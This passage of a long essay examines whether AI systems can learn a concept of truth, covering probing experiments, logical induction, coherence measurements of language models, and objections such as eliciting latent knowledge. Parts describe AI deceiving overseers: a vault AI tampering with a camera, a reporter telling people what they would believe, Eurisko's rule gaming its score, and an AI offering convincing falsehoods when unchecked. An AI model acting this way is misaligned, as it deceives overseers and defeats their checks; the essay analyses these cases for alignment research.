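Vicidomini instead intervened on the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. In several layers after the one where truth was easiest to read, Vicidomini removed the component of this network's output that lay along the truth direction. Truth became easier to read in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.014 AUROC on average, while removing a random direction had practically no effect. This control matters because any large enough change might disturb a model. But the experiment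 measured how well a probe could read the signal later on, not what the model answered, so it helps explain how the signal develops but doesn't test whether the model uses it.

Even a strong effect on answers would not show that a model has learned a concept of truth, because pushing the activations along a direction might just make the model more cautious or more confident in general. Reasoning with truth should have more specific effects. Suppose a model has read two soil surveys for a bridge and concludes from one of them that the foundations are sound. If researchers changed only the state that marks that survey as true, the model should withdraw its conclusion about the foundations but keep its conclusions about the bridge's steel. Neither Ying and colleagues nor Vicidomini ran a test of this kind.

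## Whether learning can produce a coherent concept of truth

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proved that an algorithm can learn coherent probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, without anyone programming in each of those abilities. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use. Language models provide weaker evidence. Some are now nearly coherent on certain tests, and experiments on small models show how training can produce coherence. But coherent beliefs can still be false, and how much coherence helps a system find the truth depends on the subject.

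### Uncertainty about a calculation

People can be unsure what a computer will print because they haven't seen its input, or because they haven't had time to work through the program. Standard probability theory deals only with the first kind of uncertainty, since a coherent reasoner has to be certain of the result of every calculation before doing it. For instance, it can't be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

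Garrabrant and colleagues therefore look for probabilities that a program can compute today and improve tomorrow. They treat each probability as a price. Every sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and a probability of 0.5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell that share for 50 cents. Each day goes as follows:

1. A theorem prover adds some newly proved sentences to its list.
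2. The reasoner sets prices for a finite number of sentences.
3. Traders read the prices and place orders. A trader is a program that works out its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders may change only gradually as prices change.
4. An accountant considers every way of marking sentences true or false that does not contradict what the prover has proved so far, and values each trader's shares under each of them.

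A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no such trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion for any theorem prover. Roughly, the algorithm gives each trader a limited budget, combines all the traders into one, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

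Traditional arguments for coherence use a stricter test, that nobody can ever make a certain profit by betting against the reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can make such a profit. The paper's criterion lets the reasoner lose money for a while, as long as it learns from its losses.

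### What follows from the criterion

Suppose the reasoner, like the system that judged the bridge design, keeps pricing X at 0.9 and "not X" at 0.4. If it never corrected these prices, a trader could make 30 cents from it every day, without limit. A logical inductor must therefore correct them, and in the limit its probabilities are fully coherent.

By a similar argument, each price eventually settles. If a price swung between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

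The prices can also become accurate long before a proof is found. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorems by intuition, often without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next one, even if proving it would take years. Similarly, if a simple program generates a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to price new ones close to a dollar. Where it finds no usable pattern, it learns the right frequency, such as 10% for the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7.

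No program can work out, for every program, whether it will stop, but a logical inductor can still assign sensible probabilities. If an efficient procedure generates a series of programs that never stop, the inductor learns to assign a low probability to their stopping within any computable time limit. It may still assign some probability to their stopping eventually if the theorem prover can't rule this out.

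Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that researchers have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten properties follow. This is the best theoretical support for the eventual-understanding argument, because coherence and self-knowledge emerge from a general pressure to avoid losing money.

### A sentence about its own price

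Imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who says, "You will assign this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." If you become confident that the claim is true, you make it false, and vice versa.

The formal version has one such sentence for each day, which is true exactly when the reasoner prices it below 0.8 that day. If the price stayed around 0.6, every one of these sentences would be true. A trader who bought a share a day would pay 60 cents for a dollar each time and gain without limit. If the price stayed around 0.9, every sentence would be false, and a trader could sell worthless shares for 90 cents. So the price can't stay away from 0.8.

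These profits can disappear when the price is close to 0.8. Suppose that in every 100 days the price is slightly below 0.8 on 80 days and slightly above it on 20. A trader who buys every day gains about 20 cents on each of the 80 days and loses about 80 cents on each of the 20, so $16 of gains cancels $16 of losses. Buying only on the 80 days would be profitable, but the trader's orders can change only gradually with the price, so it can't respond strongly enough to such small differences. The price converges to 0.8, and the reasoner remains about 80% confident in each sentence.

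This resembles the probabilistic reflection principle's treatment of the sentence W, except that a program can compute these prices. More generally, if a program can efficiently describe a pattern in a logical inductor's own prices, the inductor learns to assign a high probability to the claim that the pattern holds when it does and a low one when it doesn't, except in cases very close to a boundary.

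### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor's present probability for a sentence also comes to match the probability it expects, on average, to give that sentence later. This alone wouldn't amount to trust in its later beliefs, because a reasoner would also meet the condition if it gave X a probability of 0.5 and expected to discover the truth about X and then believe the opposite.

A reasoner that trusts its later probabilities should also give X a probability of at least about 0.7 now if it learns that it will later give X a probability above 0.7. This can't hold for every sentence. If X is the sentence "my later probability for X is below 0.7", then learning that the later probability is above 0.7 shows that X is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version in which the reasoner's information about its later probabilities is slightly imprecise.

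This partly makes up for the limit that Löb's theorem places on agents that reason by proof, which cannot in general trust their own future proofs. However, the guarantee covers the inductor's own later beliefs, not those of a successor with a different design, which an agent may want to build.

### The limits of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and can't select which questions are worth working on. Its guarantees apply in the limit, with only poor bounds on how quickly the prices improve, so they barely constrain how wrong a particular price may be at a given time.

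A logical inductor also depends on a built-in source of truth. Its theorem prover determines which shares pay out, so if someone gave the prover a false axiom, the inductor would learn to believe that axiom and its consequences. The inductor learns to anticipate the prover and to keep its beliefs coherent, but the designers have to choose true axioms.

### How prediction can produce a truth signal

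Training on text rewards a language model for whatever improves its predictions. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that representing truth helps because false statements tend to appear together. They checked for this pattern in about 71,000 events mentioned in news articles, which annotators had marked as having certainly happened or certainly not happened. Only 2.09% were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

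The researchers then built a miniature version of this situation. Each training text consisted of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that notices a wrong first attribute should therefore stop expecting the correct second one. When there are very many possible attributes, this reduces its prediction error by

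H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

If half the texts are true, the saving is 1 bit per text. If 99% are true, it is only about 0.08 bits.

Even that small benefit was enough for a model trained on 99% true texts to learn to distinguish true texts from false ones. The model, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with a single layer, memorised the correct attributes within its first 1,000 batches of training examples. At this stage it predicted the correct second attribute even after a wrong first one. Its activations abruptly began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, it became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was wrong.

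The separation comes from comparing the attribute the model learned in training with the one in the text. The two largely cancel out in the activations when the text pairs France with Paris, but not when it pairs France with Rome. The network then rescales its activations to a standard size, which magnifies the small numbers left after a true pair and so sharpens the prediction of the next attribute.

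Larger models partly fit this account. Llama-3-8B gave the correct final word about 4.6 times as much probability after true statements as after false ones. Shifting its activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false statements. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone that a model uses a truth signal, though the test covered only one kind of fact, the languages people speak.

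But in the miniature world, "true" just means "usual in the training data". If most of the texts had named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same process would have marked "Canberra" as false. The model also uses the signal to predict falsehoods better, by giving them a higher probability after a false statement. The experiment shows how a distinction useful for imitation can emerge without anyone specifying it. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, and their miniature texts leave out the logical connections between facts.

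### Training on one's own inferences

Text can make a model incoherent even if every author is consistent. Suppose three authors rank three bridges from oldest to newest. Ana ranks them A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. A model that learned the majority view on each pair would believe that A is older than B, B is older than C, and C is older than A.

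Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested whether a model could correct inconsistent beliefs by itself. They trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences only describe the order of 200 objects. Each training collection contained 100,000 texts by 15 simulated authors, all internally consistent. The trained models did not have consistent beliefs.

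Each model then went through 300 rounds of self-training. In every round, it wrote texts starting from beliefs it held strongly, and the program kept the texts the model scored highest. The model then trained on those and on a smaller number of examples from the original collection. Chains like the one about the bridges became less common, and the models' probabilities for combinations of statements became more coherent. Their probabilities for a statement and its negation already added up to about one before self-training. On average, though, the models got no better at giving high probabilities to what followed from their assumptions. They failed mainly on conclusions they had strongly disbelieved beforehand.

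Betz and Richardson also gave each model a new statement that contradicted its earlier beliefs. Models that kept training on their own texts came to accept the statement and adjusted related beliefs to roughly fit it. When models were instead trained on the statement and their old beliefs, without generating new texts, violations of the rule "if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C" more than quadrupled.

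This supports the idea that a system can become more coherent without a separate program to enforce logic. But self-training adds no evidence about the objects. In the bridge example, a model could restore consistency by adopting Ana's, Ben's or Carla's order, and only the construction dates could show which is right. Similarly, when language models graded themselves by majority answer, their answers kept getting more consistent while the share of correct rewards fell.

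### How coherent current models are

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures a model's incoherence as the profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked against it. For a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the design is safe" and 0.4 to its negation, that profit is 15 cents. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes limiting a model's losses to such bets, both as a definition of understanding and as a goal for training. By that standard alone, Sally in the Sally-Anne test would understand where the marble is, because her beliefs are coherent, even though she is wrong about its location.

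Exact coherence is a very demanding standard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether estimates of how far models treat statements as true, false or neither satisfied four inequalities at once. At most 0.206% of cases passed for any combination of model and subject. The test allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, so a model could fail while being close enough for any practical purpose.

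Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the size of the errors in seven recent models, using the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

Here each z is a possible explanation of some evidence, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if that explanation is right. Suppose a model reads a news source's past reports and estimates a 70% chance that the source is careful. It gives a new claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The claim's overall probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

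The table gives the average gap between a model's direct answer and the answer calculated from its other numbers, and the average gap between the direct answer and the correct probability. Both are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text a model writes while working out an answer.

| Model | Gap between own answers | Distance from correct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
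|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models contradicted themselves by less than 2 percentage points on average, and longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. All seven models did well on questions that supplied every number and required only a calculation. The gaps were largest when a model had to use evidence described in words to judge a claim with several linked parts. Haiku's average gap on these questions was 0.80.

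Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. When Potash reworded the questions, most of GLM's contradictions varied around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's contradictions were more likely to persist, which suggests that its judgments themselves conflict.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. A user who doesn't know the correct answer could therefore treat a large gap as a warning. Part of the connection is unavoidable, because if a model gives two different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong.

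A small gap gives much less assurance. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap, and DeepSeek was about as accurate as Opus despite being somewhat less coherent. Some error was inevitable because many questions used words such as "usually" where the correct answer depended on exact figures the models never saw. But this also happens outside tests, and a model that consistently misinterprets "usually" can be perfectly coherent. The comparison used only 95 sets of questions, so small differences between models mean little.

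### Concepts that programs invented

Usefulness can also justify a learned concept. In the 1970s, Lenat wrote AM, a program that started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 rules of thumb for modifying them and judging which were interesting. It arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture. Its successor, Eurisko, could also modify its own rules of thumb, and designed fleets that won a national tournament of a space-battle game.

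Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained this success in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering those programs. One program tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then the rest. Removing the comparison of items left a program that accepted any two lists of the same length, which is close to the concept of number. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics because Lisp has close ties to mathematics. As AM's concepts grew more complicated, their programs grew longer, and random changes rarely produced anything meaningful.

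Eurisko also showed how an invented rule can meet a program's standard of value without being useful. One of its new rules soon earned almost the highest possible score because, Lenat found, it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned with much less help. It received the rules and played against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept concepts that they could teach to a weaker version of the program and that seemed absent from human games. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on a new set of puzzles.

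The experiment had only four players, and practice may account for some of their improvement. Still, it is good evidence that a learned system can form useful concepts that nobody specified, and that people can learn from them. AlphaZero had an advantage because the rules of chess determine who has won. A model that learns from text about bridges gets no equally reliable signal when it is wrong.

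### When coherence leads to truth

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has suggested that models can overcome errors in their training data because true statements form a "relatively simple web" and lies don't fit into it. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, replies that this works only where truths support one another.

Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a grid of nine squares contains a single cross. If the cross is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, it can't be in the right-hand column. Someone who forgot that last fact could infer it from the other three. Geography is similar, since "Paris is west of Prague" implies that Prague is east of Paris. A model could fill gaps in such a subject by inference.

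It could also correct errors. Queloz imagines a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. The story may be perfectly consistent, but it will probably conflict with something the detective has established independently, and the detective will then trust those witnesses less. A model could likewise come to trust unreliable texts less. If two accounts were equally coherent, Queloz suggests that especially reliable sources could decide between them. People would then have to tell the model which sources those are, much as they choose what to enter in a store of facts.

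The connections between beliefs can also spread an error. Suppose an engineer knows that the steel in a bridge is sound. It follows that either the steel is sound or Paris isn't in France. If the engineer later wrongly comes to believe that the steel is unsound, but keeps the either-or statement, it follows that Paris isn't in France. Queloz calls this Burley's principle, after a medieval philosopher. A sensible engineer would drop the either-or statement, because only the belief about the steel supported it. A learned system can avoid such mistakes only if it keeps track of which beliefs support which.

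Some facts are also only loosely connected to others. A model can't deduce a stranger's telephone number from the other facts it has learned, and a wrong number might fit those facts just as well.

Queloz is mainly concerned with ethics and politics. Value pluralists, such as the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, think that values like honesty and kindness are distinct, can conflict, and cannot be measured on a common scale. If so, someone who feels they ought to tell a friend a painful truth, and also that they ought not to hurt her, may not be mistaken. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong, but both of these moral beliefs may remain after the person decides what to do, with the overruled one felt as regret. A model that removed every such conflict would describe people's values less accurately.

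Utilitarians would object that all these values are forms of a single one, such as well-being, and can therefore be compared. The conflict also need not be a contradiction, since "honesty counts in favour of telling her" and "kindness counts against it" can both be true. That weakens the claim that truths about values are inconsistent, but not Queloz's point about inference. Someone who knows both statements still can't deduce from them which value should take priority in this case, so a model can't use coherence to work this out.

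*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reply to Queloz, instead blames the design of current AI systems, which it considers indifferent to systematic connections in any subject. Models have since produced Lean proofs for open problems, and these don't fit this diagnosis well. In mathematics, at least, models can now combine known truths to reach new ones, though a proof checker can catch their mistakes there.

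### Seven ways to fall short of seeking truth

If truth-seeking were a single ability, training one part of it should improve the rest. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic tested this in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*. They define truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs by reasoning. In their example, a model trained on church texts in 1543 and asked about Copernicus would have to weigh astronomical observations against the Pope's word.

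They divided failures of truth-seeking into seven kinds:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- avoiding offence at the expense of accuracy
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias, or reasoning towards what the model already believed
- sycophancy that affects the model's reasoning as well as its answer
- inconsistent beliefs
- claims too vague for anyone to disprove.

They found promising measures for six of these, but the measure for vague claims didn't work. The test for confirmation bias relies on the idea that a good reasoner can't predict which way its own beliefs will move, a property that logical inductors acquire. If an outsider can predict from a model's initial opinion how its reasoning will change that opinion, the model is biased. Models that were more biased by this test also made worse forecasts.

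Training for one measure rarely improved another, and in about half of the combinations it had no effect or made the other measure worse. Only two combinations showed substantial transfer: training for consistency reduced confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy improved consistency on forecasting questions. Training for the other measures, including consistency, did not make forecasts more accurate. The coherence argument depends on the opposite result, that training for consistency improves accuracy.

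Success in one subject did not predict success in another. When researchers varied the instructions they gave to about ten models, the instructions that led to better forecasts didn't lead to better reviews of academic papers. Rewarding models first for thinking of relevant considerations and then for accurate forecasts also worked poorly, although each training method was successful on its own.

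The researchers describe the study as a first step. Some of their measures use other language models as judges, so poor transfer could partly reflect poor measurement. Consistency is also some evidence of quality, because users tended to give higher ratings to models whose answers were easier to predict from their other answers. But users may like an answer for reasons other than its truth.

### Marking who said what

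The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit organisation LawZero propose to build one distinction about truth into the training data and let the system learn the rest. Ordinary training text doesn't separate "the soil is dry" from "a surveyor wrote that the soil is dry". In the training data for their design, called Scientist AI, a sentence from a survey report appears as something the surveyor wrote, and it is true that the surveyor wrote it even if the soil is wet. The system then uses all its evidence, including how reliable surveyors are, to estimate whether the soil is dry.

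This is the distinction in the Sally-Anne task between what someone believes and what is true. The designers supply the two forms of statement, and training determines how much probability each statement gets. The design also avoids the objection to imitating an author who knows everything, because a system asked how many fingers are hidden should spread its probability over the possible numbers.

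Marking examples as "someone wrote that X" doesn't by itself guarantee that the system will use plain "X" to mean that X is true. If every example had that form, the system would never see what makes X true apart from someone saying it, and might take "X" to mean "reliable people say X". Designers also need statements they can safely enter in the plain form, such as proved theorems and direct measurements, and would have to test the system on questions where reliable people are wrong.

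According to Potash, the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities, has no goals of its own. Its training penalises inconsistent probabilities, and in theory only the correct Bayesian probabilities would minimise the penalty. In practice, the designers expect its direct answers to be somewhat incoherent, so they let it average over several possible explanations of the evidence, as in the calculation about the careful and careless news source.

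Potash's results give an early indication of how well such averaging works in ordinary models without this training. It helped Gemini. When Gemini's direct answer differed widely from the one calculated from explanations, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For DeepSeek and Haiku, the calculated answers were worse on average than the direct ones. DeepSeek's errors came mainly from the probabilities it gave to the explanations, and averaging carried those errors into the answer.

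## Objections to expecting understanding to develop eventually

Training can make a system's beliefs more coherent, and it can produce an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. People who accept the eventual-understanding argument expect far more, though they rarely set out why. A full version of the argument needs six premises:

1. Training rewards correct answers.
2. A concept of truth helps a system to give correct answers.
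3. Training will find such a concept.
4. The concept will be the one that people mean by "true".
5. The system will act on it.
6. All this will happen before people rely on the system.

If all six hold, designers don't need to specify truth. But if each had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be only 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

### What it would mean to understand truth

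*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so anyone who claims that an AI understands something should specify both. The system could be a single trained model, or a model with a proof checker it can use. The target here is the relation between statements and the world, not a particular subject such as bridges.

Chen and colleagues describe two main kinds of account of understanding. On *model-based* accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another. On *ability-based* accounts, it consists in what the system can do. Either kind can include further requirements, such as conscious experience or the right kind of contact with the thing to be understood.

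The definition of understanding that best suits the argument combines the two main accounts. Under this definition, a system understands truth to the extent that it has learned a concept of truth and can use it to judge statements unlike those in its training. It leaves out conscious experience, which researchers have no widely accepted way to measure. The dispute over premise 1 is partly about whether the system also needs contact with the world.

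### Words without ties to things

Premise 1 doesn't hold while a language model is learning to predict text, because a false sentence that many people write is as useful for prediction as a true one. The philosopher Catherine Legg objects more broadly in *Peirce and Generative AI* that words learned from text alone lack ties to the things they are about.

Legg relies on a classification by Charles Peirce, an American philosopher who wrote about reasoning machines in 1887. A *symbol*, such as the word "city", stands for its object by convention. An *index* is directly connected to its object, as yellow light in the sky is to a distant bushfire. An *icon* shares its object's structure, as a map of Australia shares the country's shape. Legg imagines finding a bright pink beetle and naming it *Lamprima roseata*. At first the name is an index to the beetle in front of her, and her impressions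 of its colour and habits are icons. As other people find more of these beetles and correct one another's descriptions, the impressions become general claims, which are symbols that anyone can test against the next beetle.

On this view, the builders of Cyc were wrong to try to fix the meaning of every sign in advance. The word "atom" originally meant something indivisible, but physicists kept using it after they had split one. Hand-coded definitions do not allow such changes, and Legg regards signs with fixed meanings as dead.

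Language models do better because they learn a word's meaning from how people use it. Software can represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that often appear near it. Suppose the first number measured royalty and the second maleness, with "king" at (1, 1), "man" at (0, 1) and "woman" at (0, −1). King minus man plus woman would then be (1, −1), the list we would expect for "queen". Real lists are much longer and nobody chooses what the numbers mean, but the same calculation gives a result very close to "queen".

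Legg accepts that this captures symbols, but thinks that language models lack indices and that this is why they make things up. She also thinks they lack the icons of logical form. Her example is an exchange in which ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

One reply, which Chen and colleagues describe, is that a model's words refer to things through the people who wrote its training text. They compare the model to an image classifier that outputs only "class 949". That output is about strawberries because the people who labelled the training pictures meant strawberries. Critics think this indirect link isn't enough. Some say the system needs its own senses and body. Others, including the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argue that understanding language requires intentions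 to communicate, which a model trained on text doesn't have.

Premise 1 depends on whether anything in training corrects a model when it is wrong about the world. Legg quotes OpenAI's 2022 admission that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Verifiers now provide one for mathematics and programming, and models can also consult outside tools. Her point about logical form is weaker now that recent models write valid proofs in Lean. But developers still reward models for matching what people wrote or liked, so premise 1 is true for some subjects and false for others. Training models on text written by other models connects them even less directly to the world, and repeated rounds can damage them permanently, which researchers call *model collapse*.

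### Right answers without the concept

A system may not need a concept of truth to score well. Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores actual measurements for a limited set of times. EQUATION calculates the distance d after t seconds as

d = ½gt²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right on a certain test, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. Training that rewarded only the score on this test would favour LOOK-UP.

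In a similar real case, a model trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but its map of the city was wrong in ways that its accuracy didn't reveal. When researchers used its predictions to reconstruct the map, it contained impossible streets.

But a table can only answer questions it has entries for, so LOOK-UP can't answer if it has no measurement for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 31 metres. Developers who keep asking new questions will therefore favour systems that have found what the right answers have in common. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer that changed in this way, memorising its facts long before it began to separate true texts from false ones.

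Premise 2 is therefore plausible when the training questions are too varied to memorise. However, the concept that helps may be narrower than truth. A model might do just as well with separate tests for geography and chemistry, and the probes of Ying and colleagues found both narrow and general directions.

### Artificial addition

People who hold premise 3 often say that the concept will "emerge", without explaining how. Yudkowsky mocked this kind of answer in 2007 in *Artificial Addition*. He imagines a world where people evolved the ability to add but have no idea how they do it. Their experts build calculators by typing in facts such as

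Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen

for numbers from zero to one hundred. A user who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message. A table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 100 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and one for numbers up to a million would need about a trillion.

The experts disagree about what to do next. Some want to store enough facts to cover common sense, while others want a machine that learns about numbers by observing sets of apples or reading the Web. Another group trusts in evolution or emergence. One expert thinks the only problem is computing power, and predicts there will be enough of it between 4:00 and 4:30 a.m. on 27 April 2031. Another suggests training neural networks, which could learn to add without their makers understanding how they do it.

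None of the experts asks how addition works. To add 27 and 16, a schoolchild adds 7 and 6 to get 13, writes down the 3 and carries the 1, then adds 2, 1 and 1 to get 4, which gives 43. This method needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. They can't discover it while they treat "twenty-seven" as a label without parts.

The story is an objection to relying on stores of facts as well as to expecting understanding to emerge, because its calculators only repeat what people have told them. Cyc could do more because it combined facts with general rules, but people had to supply the rules too.

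Yudkowsky also gives a real example of a missing insight. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes a burglar less likely. Researchers invented dozens of logics to deal with such cases and kept having to patch them. Graphical models, which use probabilities to represent how events depend on one another, handled the cases neatly and made it clear why the logics had failed.

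Neural networks can now learn to add without anyone programming the rule for carrying, which undermines part of Yudkowsky's satire. But language models learn from text in which people explain carrying, and nobody in his imaginary world could have written such an explanation. The models' success therefore doesn't show that training would have found the method if no human had.

Yudkowsky compares hoping for success without the key insight to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. One reader objected that random shots are still more likely to hit than no shots. Another replied that general AI is like the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be disastrous. A third pointed out that Tell must have practised on safer targets first.

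The third comment describes a sensible way to investigate premise 3. Ravfogel and colleagues did much the same when they tested a specific mechanism in a tiny model. Their result gives premise 3 more support than the word "emerge" alone did, although their model learned only to recognise what was usual in its training text.

### The diamond in the vault

Training may produce a concept that fits all the correct answers but is not the concept of truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this objection to premise 4 with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's many devices, and people can watch the room through a camera. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

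Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the thieves out, while another might let them take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted videos for both plans would look equally good.

To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

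- The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into an answer such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that.

The table shows their answers to the question about the pedestal.

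| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The designers can use the first two situations for training, but not the third, because people would give the wrong answer. In the first two, the reporters always agree, so they have the same loss. But if people mislabel some situations, training favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and the video misleads them in three. The human simulator will match all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator will match only 997.

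The Sally-Anne task has the same structure. People who rely on the camera are like Sally, who doesn't see Anne move the marble. They want to know where the marble is, but the human simulator gives the place where Sally would look.

More cameras would catch simple tricks, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding them, because a capable AI might find plans that deceive every camera. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes situations that look the same on video. But the Alignment Research Center notes in *ELK prize results* that a reporter could earn this reward by making its answers random.

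Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and translating this into words may be the most natural way to answer. *Core assumptions of ELK* adds the condition that the diamond must be a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people. Otherwise there may be no natural difference between the two reporters. Diamonds probably meet this condition, because a predictor that ignored solid objects would make poor predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* suggests that without an argument of this kind, whether the reporter gives the truth or what people believe might as well depend on a coin flip.

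### Knowing without acting

Suppose a person regularly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, even though researchers can show that the person's brain contains information corresponding to the law. Chen and colleagues think we might hesitate to say that this person understands the law. An AI could likewise represent the truth without acting on it, which would make premise 5 false.

This possibility was central to a conversation about MIRI's strategy on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, met three people who doubted their approach: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now head of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements after all five approved it. The edited transcript is available as Open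 Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI with the goal of producing smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, so its programmers see it make people happy thousands of times and conclude that making people happy is its goal. Once it becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces, it does that instead. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought its model of the world must be very brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal.

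The same thing could happen with truth. If training rewards an AI for answers that people accept, telling the truth may be its best strategy as long as people can check the answers. When they can't, a convincing falsehood may earn the same reward, even if the AI internally represents it as false.

Yudkowsky did not expect a powerful AI to have seriously inaccurate beliefs. An AI that expects objects to fall upwards will make bad predictions, so it will either correct itself or stop working. In his phrase, "reality bites back" against false beliefs, but not against bad goals. An AI that wants to make paperclips can learn everything about the world without starting to want something else.

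Steinhardt partly agreed. He expected an AI to form concepts of the things people care about, because such concepts help to predict people, but he thought nothing would connect them to its actions. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about the concepts, expecting the AI to form a single category of whatever makes people approve, including all the ways to fool them.

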